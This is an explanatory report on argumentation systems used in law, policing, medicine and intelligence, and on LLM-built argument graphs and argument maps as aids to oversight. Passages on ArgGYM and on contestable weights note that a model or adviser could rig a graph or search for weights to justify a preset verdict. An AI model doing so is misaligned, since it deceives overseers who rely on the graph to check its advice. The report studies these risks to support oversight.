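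| System | Task | Who supplied the knowledge | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO and CATO | Argue about US trade secrets from past cases | Researchers who read the cases | HYPO: research prototype; CATO: tests with law students |
| Dutch fraud intake | Advise people whether to report a fraud | Police and prosecution experts, with researchers | Public use since September 2019 |
| Dutch web shop checker | Help analysts spot malicious shops | Police experts, with researchers | In place at the police |
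| Hunter and Williams's method | Compare medical treatments | Published trials, plus general rules by the researchers | Comparison with three guidelines |
| CISpaces | Help intelligence analysts weigh hypotheses | The analysts, afresh for each problem | Prototype that professionals have assessed |

### Arguing from decided cases

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO in the 1980s for disputes in which one company accuses another of taking its trade secrets. The program compared a new dispute with decided cases along "dimensions", such as how many outsiders the accuser had told its secrets. It cited a precedent for one side, answered for the other by pointing out differences or citing another precedent, and then replied for the first side. It could also vary the facts of the dispute. Odekerken (2024) explains in *Arguing with incomplete information* that this helps lawyers prepare for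 trial, because they can't yet be certain of every fact in the case.

CATO, which Vincent Aleven described in a 1997 doctoral thesis, replaced the dimensions with 26 factors that are simply present or absent, each favouring one side. For example, having taken security measures helps the company's case, and having revealed the secret in negotiations hurts it. Aleven wanted to teach law students to argue from cases, so the main test was whether they learned. Students who used CATO improved their basic skills about as much as those taught by an experienced instructor, but the instructor's students wrote better legal memos.

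Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later combined factors like CATO's with a short list of the legal issues in a trade secrets claim to predict who would win. Their system was right in about 90% of the nearly 200 decided cases it was tested on. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have since reported similar or better accuracy for hand-built models of other areas of law, including the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, though on small sets of cases.

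These scores are impressive, but in the trade secrets work people had already read each case and recorded which factors were present. When Ashley and Brüninghaus had a program find the factors in the text, the predictions became much less accurate. Deciding whether a company "took security measures" can be a large part of the dispute, and someone who records the factors knowing who won may favour those that fit the outcome. But the programs' results are easy to contest, since a lawyer can look up the precedent and argue that it differs from the present case.

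### Reporting fraud to the Dutch police

The Dutch police were receiving 42,000 reports a year of fraud in buying and selling when the intake tool was launched, according to Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. Officers who reviewed the reports found that about 10,000 of them described no crime. Other reports left out important facts, so analysts had to write back with questions. Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports*, thought the task ideal for automation because there were so many reports and the law was simple, consisting of one article of the criminal code and a fairly small set of precedents.

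An earlier attempt had used machine learning to decide which reports to accept and which to discard. It did well on reports to accept (F1 0.952) and less well on those to discard (0.675). But its explanation for accepting a report might be that the text contained words like "never" and "tickets", which is no use to a victim or a prosecutor. Odekerken adds that there were no good training data, because analysts had often lacked the time to ask every relevant question.

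The police and Utrecht University therefore wrote rules in a version of ASPIC+. Under one rule, a case is fraud if the person paid, nothing arrived and the seller used a deceptive trick. Other rules define what counts as a trick, such as a fake parcel-tracking code. The 43 rules depend on only 15 facts that a member of the public can supply. The rules lead to seven possible follow-up actions, including accepting or rejecting the report, consulting a human expert and treating the matter as a civil dispute.

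Suppose someone writes that they agreed to buy a games console from a seller in a distant town, waited two weeks and received nothing. The program uses text patterns to pick out the facts it recognises, and shows them to the writer for correction. This deals with much of the translation problem, because the writer experienced the events and has to confirm only a few plain statements. The program then computes the grounded extension and tests whether each of the seven conclusions is "stable", meaning that no further answer could change its status.

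In this case the buyer never said whether they had paid, so the conclusions aren't stable. The program lists the questions whose answers could help settle them and asks the one that police experts ranked highest. It skips questions that no longer matter. For example, if the seller has already refunded the money, there is no legal basis for a fraud case, whatever else the buyer adds.

Checking stability by brute force would mean trying up to 5,443,200 combinations of answers. The program instead uses an approximation that takes about 1.7 milliseconds. According to a chapter in Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues' *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023), the approximation can mistake a settled case for an open one but never the reverse, so the worst result is an unnecessary question.

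### How good is the advice?

People had used the tool over 300,000 times by the time of Odekerken's thesis. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register still listed it as in use in November 2025, in the entry *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*. Users who answered a pop-up poll in its first years gave it 4.3 out of 5 on average. Police analysts, who usually decide without considering the tool's advice, agree with it on about 85% of the reports they receive. Some disagreements arise because the analysts have later information, for instance that a shop has since turned out to be malicious.

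The 85% agreement rate is less informative than it looks. In the data used for the machine-learning attempt, analysts discarded only 16% of reports, so a program that always advised acceptance would have agreed with them 84% of the time. Using the police's estimate of 10,000 unfounded reports in 42,000, that figure would be about 76%. These comparisons are rough, since the tool offers seven kinds of advice and has probably changed which reports people submit. A breakdown by type of advice would be much more informative than the overall rate. Analysts also never see the cases of people who follow the tool's advice not to file a report, which is where a wrong rejection would do the most harm.

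Anyone can file a report against the tool's advice, and the police process every report regardless. According to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, 72% of the people the tool advised not to file a report did so anyway. In an experiment, giving people a specific reason, such as that they had not waited long enough, cut this to 9.4%. At the request of the police, the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen then rewrote all the tool's negative advice to include such reasons.

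A specific reason gives people something to dispute, so someone who has in fact waited long enough can see the mistake. But the experiment measured whether people complied and didn't assess whether they were right to. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two later experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, in which explanations of any kind made people trust a mock version of the tool more. The effect may come from seeing that the government made an effort to explain. If so, a bad explanation could also dissuade a real victim from reporting a crime.

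### Web shops, treatments and intelligence

No legal rule defines when a web shop is malicious, so for this task the Dutch police combined rules with precedents. Rules establish which good and bad signs a shop shows, and a program then compares the shop with ones that analysts have already judged. If a new shop has every bad sign of one they judged malicious, and no good sign that the earlier shop lacked, the program classifies it as malicious too. If no precedent settles the case, the program returns "undecided".

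An analyst can overrule the program on any of the signs. For example, the program may conclude that a shop is misusing a quality label because it found the logo on the site and the label's owner has no record of the shop, but the analyst may see that the image is not the logo. The program also lists facts that could still change the advice, such as whether a test payment goes to a foreign bank account.

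Shop owners are in a weaker position, even though the police may take their sites offline. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) uses an altered version of the system as its example because the real one could not be published. Secrecy makes some sense when fraudsters adapt to whatever the police look for, but it prevents outsiders from checking the rules. Odekerken gives no accuracy figures for the web shop checker.

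In 2012, the computer scientist Anthony Hunter and the cancer doctor Matthew Williams published a method for combining the results of clinical trials. Each result becomes an argument that one treatment is better than another, or that the two are equally good, on an outcome such as survival or side effects. The user states which outcomes matter most and how large a difference has to be to count. Arguments for opposite conclusions attack each other, and further arguments attack any that rest on weak evidence.

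Hunter and Williams applied the method to the evidence in three published guidelines, which covered 16 treatments and 56 items of evidence. Each time, the method's top treatment was one the guideline recommended. This is encouraging, but three guidelines is a small sample, and the guideline writers had already found and selected the trials. Agreement with a guideline also doesn't show that patients would do better. The method's main advantage is that a doctor or patient who cares more about side effects can change the ranking and see whether the answer changes. It also needs far less rule-writing for each disease, because medical researchers already report trials in a fairly standard form.

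Intelligence analysts can use CISpaces to graph their evidence and reasoning on any subject. It prompts them with argumentation schemes and critical questions, and its algorithms work out which hypotheses remain plausible. It can also pull in claims from social media and draft a report. Colleagues can contest a conclusion by adding an attack to the graph. Because the system has no fixed subject, analysts have to build a new graph for every problem. Its developers asked intelligence professionals to assess it, which is a good way to learn whether analysts would want such a tool, but there seem to be no published figures on whether it makes their conclusions more accurate.

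### What the rules cost

Turning people's expertise into rules is difficult, a problem researchers have called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck since about 1980. Vasileiou and colleagues say argumentation has had limited practical use largely because it needs hand-crafted knowledge. The Dutch intake tool took several years to develop, although that includes work on the algorithms and language processing as well as the 43 rules.

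Scheffers studied the bottleneck by asking five researchers in AI and law to write rules for the same legal article on fraud. They worked in two groups for 75 minutes, and one group could use ChatGPT. The groups produced 14 and 13 rules, and neither interpreted the article entirely correctly. The article requires that someone intends to benefit unlawfully and uses a false name, tricks or a web of lies to induce a victim to hand something over. The group with ChatGPT treated the false name and the tricks as forms of unlawful benefit, which merges two requirements into one.

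The other group kept the three requirements apart but struggled with weak evidence. An offer that is too good to be true makes fraud more likely without proving it, and the participants wanted to attach numbers to such evidence, which the software didn't allow. They also wavered on whether a missing fact should count as false or unknown. As printed in the paper, one of their rules uses the fact "you_receive" and another uses "receive". A program that matches facts by name would treat these as unrelated, so the rule for buyers who hadn't received the goods could still apply to one who had.

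ChatGPT helped its group get started, but the rules it wrote fitted the example cases too closely to be useful for other cases. The study was small, its participants were not fraud experts, and Scheffers deliberately gave them too little time. The police experts had years. Odekerken recalls that they found the rules for fraud fairly straightforward to write but had difficulty with the rules behind counterarguments, because experts without training in logic couldn't easily foresee how an attack would affect the rest of the system. The developers built a display that showed the effect of adding or removing a fact. They also gave the experts sample sets of facts and asked for a verdict on each, so the experts could judge cases instead of logic.

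In 2023 the police also had two broader systems, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues class both as proofs of concept. One helped users choose among more than 600 types of crime, some of them very similar, and the other listed the actions an officer should take. The second was meant to let police experts update the rules without a specialist in argumentation, though Odekerken expects many experts to find this challenging.

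### Why narrow subjects come first

One heavily used public system is weak evidence for a general pattern, and its success may be due in large part to researchers who worked inside the police. But the intake tool had advantages that few arguments share. Fifteen facts cover most of what matters, the person using it usually knows them, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The police could also settle some questions by making a rule. For instance, a police directive requires buyers to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting a fraud, so nobody has to show that five days is the right number.

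The difficulty returned when the experts decided to extend the tool to attempted fraud, in which the buyer becomes suspicious in time and never pays. There was no settled answer to whether the police should still turn away someone who hasn't waited five days, and the experts found it hard to choose one, although the solver could apply either in milliseconds.

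## What changes when language models build the argument graph?

The Dutch police needed years of experts' time to write rules for one kind of fraud. A language model can write arguments for and against almost any claim in seconds, which largely removes the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. But no expert has approved those arguments, and the graph comes from the same kind of system as the advice an overseer wants to check. Most systems that build graphs this way also have the model rate the strength of each argument, then use a formula to turn the ratings into a verdict.

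### Arguments with scores

In a weighted argument graph, every argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and links can show support as well as attack. The usual formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It begins with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their starting scores, and works towards the main claim. For each argument it does the following:

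1. Combine the attackers' final strengths v₁, v₂, … vₙ into one number, a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). Combine the supporters' strengths into p in the same way. If there are no attackers, a is 0, and if there are no supporters, p is 0.
2. Adjust the argument's starting score, s. If a is larger than p, the final strength is s − s(a − p). If p is larger, it is s + (1 − s)(p − a). If they are equal, it stays at s.

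Suppose that in the speed-limit exchange C attacks B, and both B and D attack A. This leaves out A's attack on D because it would create a loop, and scores in a graph with loops may never settle, as Yin, Potyka and colleagues note in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025). Let the starting scores be 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.4 for D.

Nothing attacks C, so it stays at 0.8. B falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The combined attack on A is 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.4) = 0.472, so A ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.472 = 0.264. Without C, B stays at 0.6, the combined attack is 0.76, and A ends at 0.12.

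In Dung's framework, C defeats B completely, so A is accepted as if nobody had raised B. Here B still weakens A slightly, since A would have ended at 0.3 without it. That seems reasonable, because C only partly answers B.

Systems that need a yes or no usually accept a claim if its final score is above 0.5. A fails this test with or without C, but only because nothing in the graph supports it. Suppose we redraw the graph so that the main claim is "cut the limit" and the fall in injuries is a separate argument that supports it. The main claim starts at 0.5 and the injury argument at 0.7. B now attacks the injury argument, and D attacks the main claim. The main claim ends at 0.608, so the system accepts it.

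The table also includes results for quadratic energy, another common formula. This formula adds up the supporters' strengths, subtracts the attackers', and turns the difference x into an effect of size x²/(1 + x²), which is close to zero when x is small.

| How the graph is drawn | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| A as a single argument | 0.264 | 0.315 |
| A as a single argument, without C | 0.12 | 0.25 |
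| Claim and injury evidence separate | 0.608 | 0.523 |
| Claim and injury evidence separate, without C | 0.44 | 0.506 |

Redrawing the graph changes the verdict under both formulas. If C is missing from the redrawn graph, the verdict also depends on the formula. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) points out that under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a score near 1 reduces its target's score almost to 0, however high it started. This may suit safety-critical decisions, but it makes the result fragile when the scores are uncertain. Under quadratic energy, a single attacker of strength 1 only halves its target's score.

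DF-QuAD also counts a reworded argument as a new one, because the formula can't detect duplicates. If an adviser listed D five times in different words, each at 0.4, the combined attack would be 0.92 and the claim would fall from 0.608 to 0.347.

### What does a score of 0.4 mean?

According to *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024), a starting score can represent either how credible an argument is or how important it is. The two can differ greatly. Residents would almost certainly lose time because of the cut, so D might get 0.95 for credibility, which would lower the claim to 0.333. But a council that cares little about short delays might give D 0.2 for importance, which would raise the claim to 0.708.

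Yin and colleagues study graphs that record belief and relevance separately, with belief as a score on each argument and relevance as a weight on each link. Their program measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the final result, and it can also search for weights that produce a chosen result. They tested it only on artificial graphs. An overseer could use the measurements to see which judgments deserve the most thought, but an adviser could use the search to justify a verdict chosen in advance.

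### Asking a model for arguments and scores

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes ArgLLMs, a system that decides whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of those. In both versions, the model then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD calculates the verdict. The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true.

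They tested the system on 500 claims from each of three collections, which covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam problems. Half the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the version with one argument on each side. The middle column averages the results over all three collections and seven fairly small or old models.

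| Method | Average of seven models | GPT-4o on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 66 | 85 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 68 | 85 |
| Ask how confident the model is | 66 | 82 |
| ArgLLMs, claim starts at 0.5 | 60 | 74 |
| ArgLLMs, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLMs as about as accurate as step-by-step reasoning, which is roughly true when the claim's starting score is the model's own confidence in it. But that version is hardly more accurate than the confidence alone, and the tree gives no reasons for that confidence. When the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on arguments and scores that an overseer can see. GPT-4o is then 11 points less accurate than when asked directly, so the arguments the models wrote were a worse guide to the truth than their unexplained opinions.

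They also call the tree a faithful explanation, because the verdict follows from it by arithmetic. This is an advantage over a model's written reasoning, which may have little to do with its answer. But the arithmetic explains only the step from scores to verdict. If the model gives an objection a score of 0.9, the tree does not show why, so the overseer still doesn't know what caused the AI to reach its conclusion.

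The scoring method makes a large difference to accuracy. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four methods on the same collections. Three of them have the model generate ten answers and measure how much they vary. The fourth asks the model for a number, and it was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations of model, collection and settings. With GPT-4o mini on the misconceptions, and claims starting at 0.5, accuracy was 75% with this method and 51% with the worst of the others. Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, on small models. They could compare the methods because they already knew which claims were true, and a council choosing a speed limit has no such list of answers.

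A model that scores each argument separately may also score rival arguments inconsistently. To avoid this, *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has a judge model compare each supporting argument with each attacking one and pick the more persuasive. It estimates the arguments' strengths from these comparisons, using a standard statistical model in which an argument of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). It then averages these estimates with the original scores and applies a formula like DF-QuAD. In one medical example, the arguments for and against started equally strong, and the comparisons corrected a wrong verdict.

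ART was usually more accurate than ArgLLMs. With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, ART scored 69% on the medical claims, 76% on the reasoning questions and 79% on the misconceptions, while ArgLLMs scored 68% on all three. Asking the same model directly whether the claims were true did better than both, scoring 76%, 81% and 82%. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that extra arguments can add noise for larger models, but they also conclude that ART consistently beats ordinary prompting, which these figures contradict. Picking the more persuasive argument is also risky, because it can be wrong.

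In both studies, the strongest model did best without a tree. Today's best models may write much better arguments, but they also give better direct answers, so a tree may still reduce accuracy. The case for using one depends mainly on whether it helps people find and correct mistakes.

### Correcting a verdict

If a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, the reply is hard to predict. The effect of changing a weighted argument graph is easier to predict. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the number of attacks between it and the claim is even, and "con" if the number is odd. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is therefore pro. They prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its score never weakens the claim, and adding a con argument or raising its score never strengthens it.

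The proof allows a correction to have no effect. If D had a strength of 1 in the original speed-limit tree, A's final strength would be 0, and no change to B or C could raise it. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of these properties.

In one example, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because the model had given a fallacious objection a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 produced the right verdict. A user could correct an error this way, but a user with a mistaken complaint could just as easily make a correct verdict wrong. The guarantee is about which way the verdict moves, so the user has to know which way is right.

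*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website where people can do this themselves. They can add arguments, upload documents they trust or change a score with a slider. The website generates at most two levels of arguments, to avoid overloading users. In the redrawn speed-limit graph, the injury evidence is on level one, B on level two and C on level three. The website would therefore leave C out unless the user thought of it and added it, and under DF-QuAD the claim fails without C.

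### Correcting the rules for every case

Correcting one ArgLLMs tree doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake on the next claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to carry corrections over to later cases. A language model reads policy documents and builds a general graph for each option, in which each argument has a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model extracts the facts, and a program deletes the arguments whose conditions the facts don't meet. DF-QuAD then scores each option.

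They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. One invented patient is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The program deletes the two arguments for surgery because they apply only if surgeons can remove the tumour safely. Two arguments against surgery remain. One, with a score of 0.88, is that doctors should do a biopsy instead when the tumour's location makes surgery unsafe. The other, with a score of 0.7, is that trials have not shown that surgery helps elderly patients live longer than a biopsy does. Their combined strength is 0.964, which lowers the score for surgery from 0.5 to 0.02.

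The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with labels from rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed. ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the labels, depending on the model and settings. When asked directly, the same two models matched 88% and 86%, but this used far more computing. Dejl and colleagues think ArgEval's results varied so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

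Their measure is also lenient. A "recommended" label matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If those ranges include their end points, a program that scored every treatment 0.5 would match every label. They also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, and the best versions of ArgEval did well on that too.

They then took a version of ArgEval with middling results and corrected its advice for the 85-year-old, for whom it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. They adjusted some of the radiotherapy scores in the general graph and clarified two definitions so that the model would count a tumour in the thalamus as one that surgeons can't safely remove. Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as that model's rate when prompted directly.

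This could help an overseer much more than correcting one verdict at a time, because an expert's work on one case would improve many others. But the invented patients differed in only four medically relevant ways, and a third had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clearer definition could fix many cases at once. Real patients vary far more. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, and the researchers could check their changes against the correct labels. Dejl and colleagues leave user tests to future work.

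### Can models tell why an argument fails?

An overseer might also want the model to explain which objection defeated a claim. Deveci and colleagues included this among the twelve tasks in ArgGYM. The model must find where the support for a failed claim breaks down and which arguments are responsible. Almost all the tasks use rules written in symbols, and a solver checks the answers. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the 1,440 problems overall but only 57.5% of those on diagnosing defeat.

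Its diagnoses were usually almost right, with an average of 93.6 out of 100 when partly correct answers earned credit. But a diagnosis that wrongly blames one argument could lead an overseer to investigate the wrong evidence. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's commercial models, which may do better.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it when the solver confirmed its answers. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from six tasks that involve changing a set of rules to get a requested result, such as making an accepted claim fail. Success on these rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Success on the other six tasks, which involve analysing an argument or putting it into symbols, rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%, although the training gave partial credit on four of them.

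This imbalance is worrying for oversight, because a model with these skills would be much better at rigging an argument than at explaining one. The training also barely improved the model's performance on some tasks in ordinary language. In one test, the model almost never withdrew a conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training. This was one training run on one small model, so other methods might give a better balance.

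### Checking the graph

A solver will calculate a verdict even from a bad graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that nothing in ArgLLMs checks the scores or whether the model has confused support with attack. Developers who do check such graphs usually use another language model to review them.

Bąba and Chudziak compared a model reviewer with a simple program. They began with 112 short texts whose arguments people had already turned into graphs, then damaged copies of the graphs by removing a required field, giving two items the same label, pointing a link at something that didn't exist, or making a claim support itself in a circle. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined each graph three times and caught at least 96% of each kind of damage in at least one attempt.

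However, the reviewer also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and its verdict changed between identical attempts on 6.2% of them. The exact checks caught all the damage and objected to none of the undamaged graphs. They took about a millisecond per graph, while the reviewer took almost three seconds. The reviewer made more false objections to graphs that contained exceptions, partly because it sometimes mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

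The exact checks were bound to do better in this comparison, since the damage consisted of precisely the faults they were written to find. The graphs were also small, with three to ten items each. But the result shows that using a language model for such checks is wasteful. It also shows that a system that sends graphs back for repair whenever the model reports a fault would send back about one good graph in ten.

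In another part of the study, a fault escaped both kinds of check. A model wrote graphs for the same texts and was supposed to name an argumentation scheme for each argument. In 24 of the 112 graphs, it used names that are not schemes, such as "undercutter argument". The program missed them because it had no list of permitted names, and the reviewer had no rule to apply. A list would have let the program catch all of these names, but not a real scheme that was wrong for the argument.

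Bąba and Chudziak propose checking graphs in this order:

1. A program checks the structure of every graph and confirms that each statement appears in the source text. It rejects any graph that fails.
2. A solver evaluates every graph that passes. It blocks graphs that it can't evaluate, and flags those whose own main claim ends up defeated or undecided.
3. A language model reviews what exact methods can't decide, such as whether the graph matches the text. If the system is unsure, models debate the point.
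4. A person decides whatever is still unresolved.

They did not build the solver stage, so its benefits are predictions. The solver could give a useful warning if an adviser recommended lowering the speed limit when its own graph left that claim undecided. But a mistake that made the main claim look stronger would not trigger the warning. If the model left out an objection, or recorded it as support, the graph could easily pass the first two stages.

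That leaves the model reviewer to catch the errors that matter most, and a person sees only the cases the models could not settle. If a misreading seems plausible to both the model that wrote the graph and the model that reviewed it, the overseer would never see it. For judging schemes and standards of proof, Bąba and Chudziak suggest that people check a small sample. Overseers could do the same with whole graphs, comparing a random sample of those that passed every earlier stage with the original text.

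## Does drawing an argument as a map help people judge it?

The argument graphs described so far are meant for solvers. An argument map uses similar boxes and arrows to help people judge an argument themselves. Logic teachers drew such diagrams in the nineteenth century. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. It used symbols for testimony, circumstances and explanations, and lines to show which items strengthened or weakened others. Wigmore warned that a chart could show lawyers what they believed and how they had come to believe it, but not whether they should believe it. Few lawyers adopted the method, which was slow to do by hand.

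In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based maps, in which a group solving a problem writes down an issue, such as what the speed limit should be, then the possible answers, then the arguments for and against each answer. This format suits questions with more than two options. In the late 1990s Tim van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed Reason!Able, a program that let students draw and rearrange maps quickly, and later a second program, Rationale. Most of the evidence about mapping comes from courses that use such software.

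### Mapping the speed-limit argument

*Using computer-assisted argument mapping to teach reasoning* (Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, 2018) sets out the usual rules. Each box contains one claim, written as a complete sentence that could be true or false. A box can't contain reasoning, so a sentence with "because" in it has to be split into two boxes. The mapper groups premises that work together into a single reason, and keeps them separate from reasons that would support the conclusion on their own. To tell the difference, the mapper can suppose that one premise is false and ask whether the other still supports the conclusion at all.

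Mapping courses also teach two tests for missing premises. The "rabbit rule" requires every important term in a conclusion to appear in one of its premises, since nobody can pull a rabbit out of an empty hat. The "holding hands" rule requires every important term in a premise to appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason. Here is the speed-limit exchange with some of its unstated premises added:

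- **The city should cut the limit from 50 to 30 km/h.**
  - Because:
    - A cut would reduce injuries here.
      - Because:
        - Injuries fell 20% in another city after it cut its limit.
        - The cut caused that fall. *(unstated)*
          - However (B): Injuries there would have fallen anyway.
            - Because: That city acted after an unusually bad year.
            - However (C): Similar roads without the cut saw no fall.
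        - The other city is similar to this one.
    - The city should do what reduces injuries. *(unstated)*
  - However (D): The cut would cost residents time.

Applying the rabbit rule revealed the last unstated premise, which the translation into logic also needed to account for the word "should". D breaks the rule too, because it needs an unstated premise like "the city should not make residents lose time". Each side therefore left out the claim that the other side rejects.

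C fails the holding hands rule because "similar roads" appears nowhere else in its part of the map. The obvious fix is to add "if injuries in that city would have fallen anyway, they would have fallen on similar roads too". Writing that down makes it easier to see that C has a gap, because the similar roads may not have just had a bad year. The map also shows that nobody has given evidence that the two cities are similar. But neither rule would have prompted the mapper to add D if the residents hadn't raised it.

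Davies and colleagues also say that students who read a debate in prose often count the mistakes and decide against the side that made more. They say a map separates the reasons, which makes it easier to see that a bad reason doesn't weaken a good one.

### Do mapping courses make people reason better?

Researchers usually report the results of these courses as an effect size, which is the improvement divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

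*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (Van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average effect was about 0.7, and about 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. Other meta-analyses had found gains of about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from college critical thinking courses of all kinds.

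These comparisons are indirect, because most of the evidence is before-and-after scores with no control group. That design tends to overstate a course's effect slightly. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises the larger meta-analysis, in which the average effect of critical-thinking teaching was 0.39 in before-and-after studies and 0.30 in randomised ones. Van Gelder's 0.7 is still well above the 0.39 from studies of the same design.

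The choice of test is a bigger worry. Many of the mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some questions and aren't equally difficult. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, cite studies in which students took both this test and logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), and the effect was a third as large on the LSAT questions. If that ratio held generally, van Gelder's figure of 0.7 would fall to between 0.2 and 0.3. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most purpose-built tests of critical thinking fall short of psychometric standards, and that even the reliable ones may mainly measure intelligence or careful reading.

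The teacher's enthusiasm could also explain some of the gains, since van Gelder had developed both the method and the software. Charles Twardy suspected this at first, but after teaching the course himself, he concludes in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that the mapping was the key to Melbourne's success.

Cullen and colleagues ran a better test at Princeton, with 105 first-year students who took a seminar between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped arguments from philosophy papers for at least ten hours a week, including homework, and received detailed individual feedback. The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted a place on the seminar. Both groups answered LSAT questions at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, while the others got 0.5 more, an effect size of 0.71.

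The seminar students had started slightly behind, though, and students with lower scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also had a grader mark essays on the same topics without knowing who wrote them. The 15 essays from seminar students scored higher than the 44 essays from a lecture course, with an effect size of 0.87.

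This is good evidence that the seminar worked, but not that the diagrams were the reason. The comparison students had no training in analysing arguments, and the seminar students might have improved as much by analysing arguments in prose, with the same ten hours a week of close reading and expert feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and in 2018 they were running laboratory experiments to separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the rest of the training. Crudele and Raffaghelli, in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, have since reported encouraging early results from an Italian university, but improvement over a course can't show whether the diagrams caused it.

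*A critical review of argument visualization tools* describes an older experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of the diagram. Sixty students, working in pairs, organised the evidence on an unsolved scientific question. The researchers randomly assigned them to draw a graph, fill in a table or write plain text. The table group did slightly better than the graph group, which did slightly better than the text group, but the groups did not differ significantly on a later test or in their essays. The students had used the software only briefly, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer practice, but it doesn't support the idea that drawing a diagram improves reasoning immediately.

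### Reading a map that someone else drew

An overseer is more likely to receive a finished map from an AI than to spend a semester learning to draw maps. The classroom trials provide little evidence about whether finished maps help, since students may learn most from working out the structure themselves.

In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma gave American volunteers an argument for a wall on the border with Mexico to read, either as prose or as a map with the same content, and asked how intelligent the argument was. Opponents of the wall rated the prose version lower than supporters did, but the two sides gave the map version similar ratings. Opponents' ratings differed between the formats with an effect size of 0.63.

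The map's logical layout, rather than the appeal of a diagram, seems to have made the difference. Cullen and Sharma tested this by shuffling the boxes so that the map looked similar but no longer contained an argument. Opponents rated the shuffled map 3.6 on average and supporters rated it 4.8, close to their ratings of the prose.

This was a pilot with fewer than 200 people in each comparison, and the researchers looked at many outcomes and subgroups. They measured whether readers thought better of an argument they disliked, not whether readers judged it correctly. Opponents who saw the map became slightly more favourable to the wall. That is an improvement if they had unfairly dismissed a good argument, but a clear map might do the same for a bad one. The pilot didn't test whether people find more of the flaws in an argument when it is shown as a map, which an overseer would need to know.

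### Intelligence analysts and a table of hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long used a related method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that confirms their favourite theory. Analysts draw a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. They then prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

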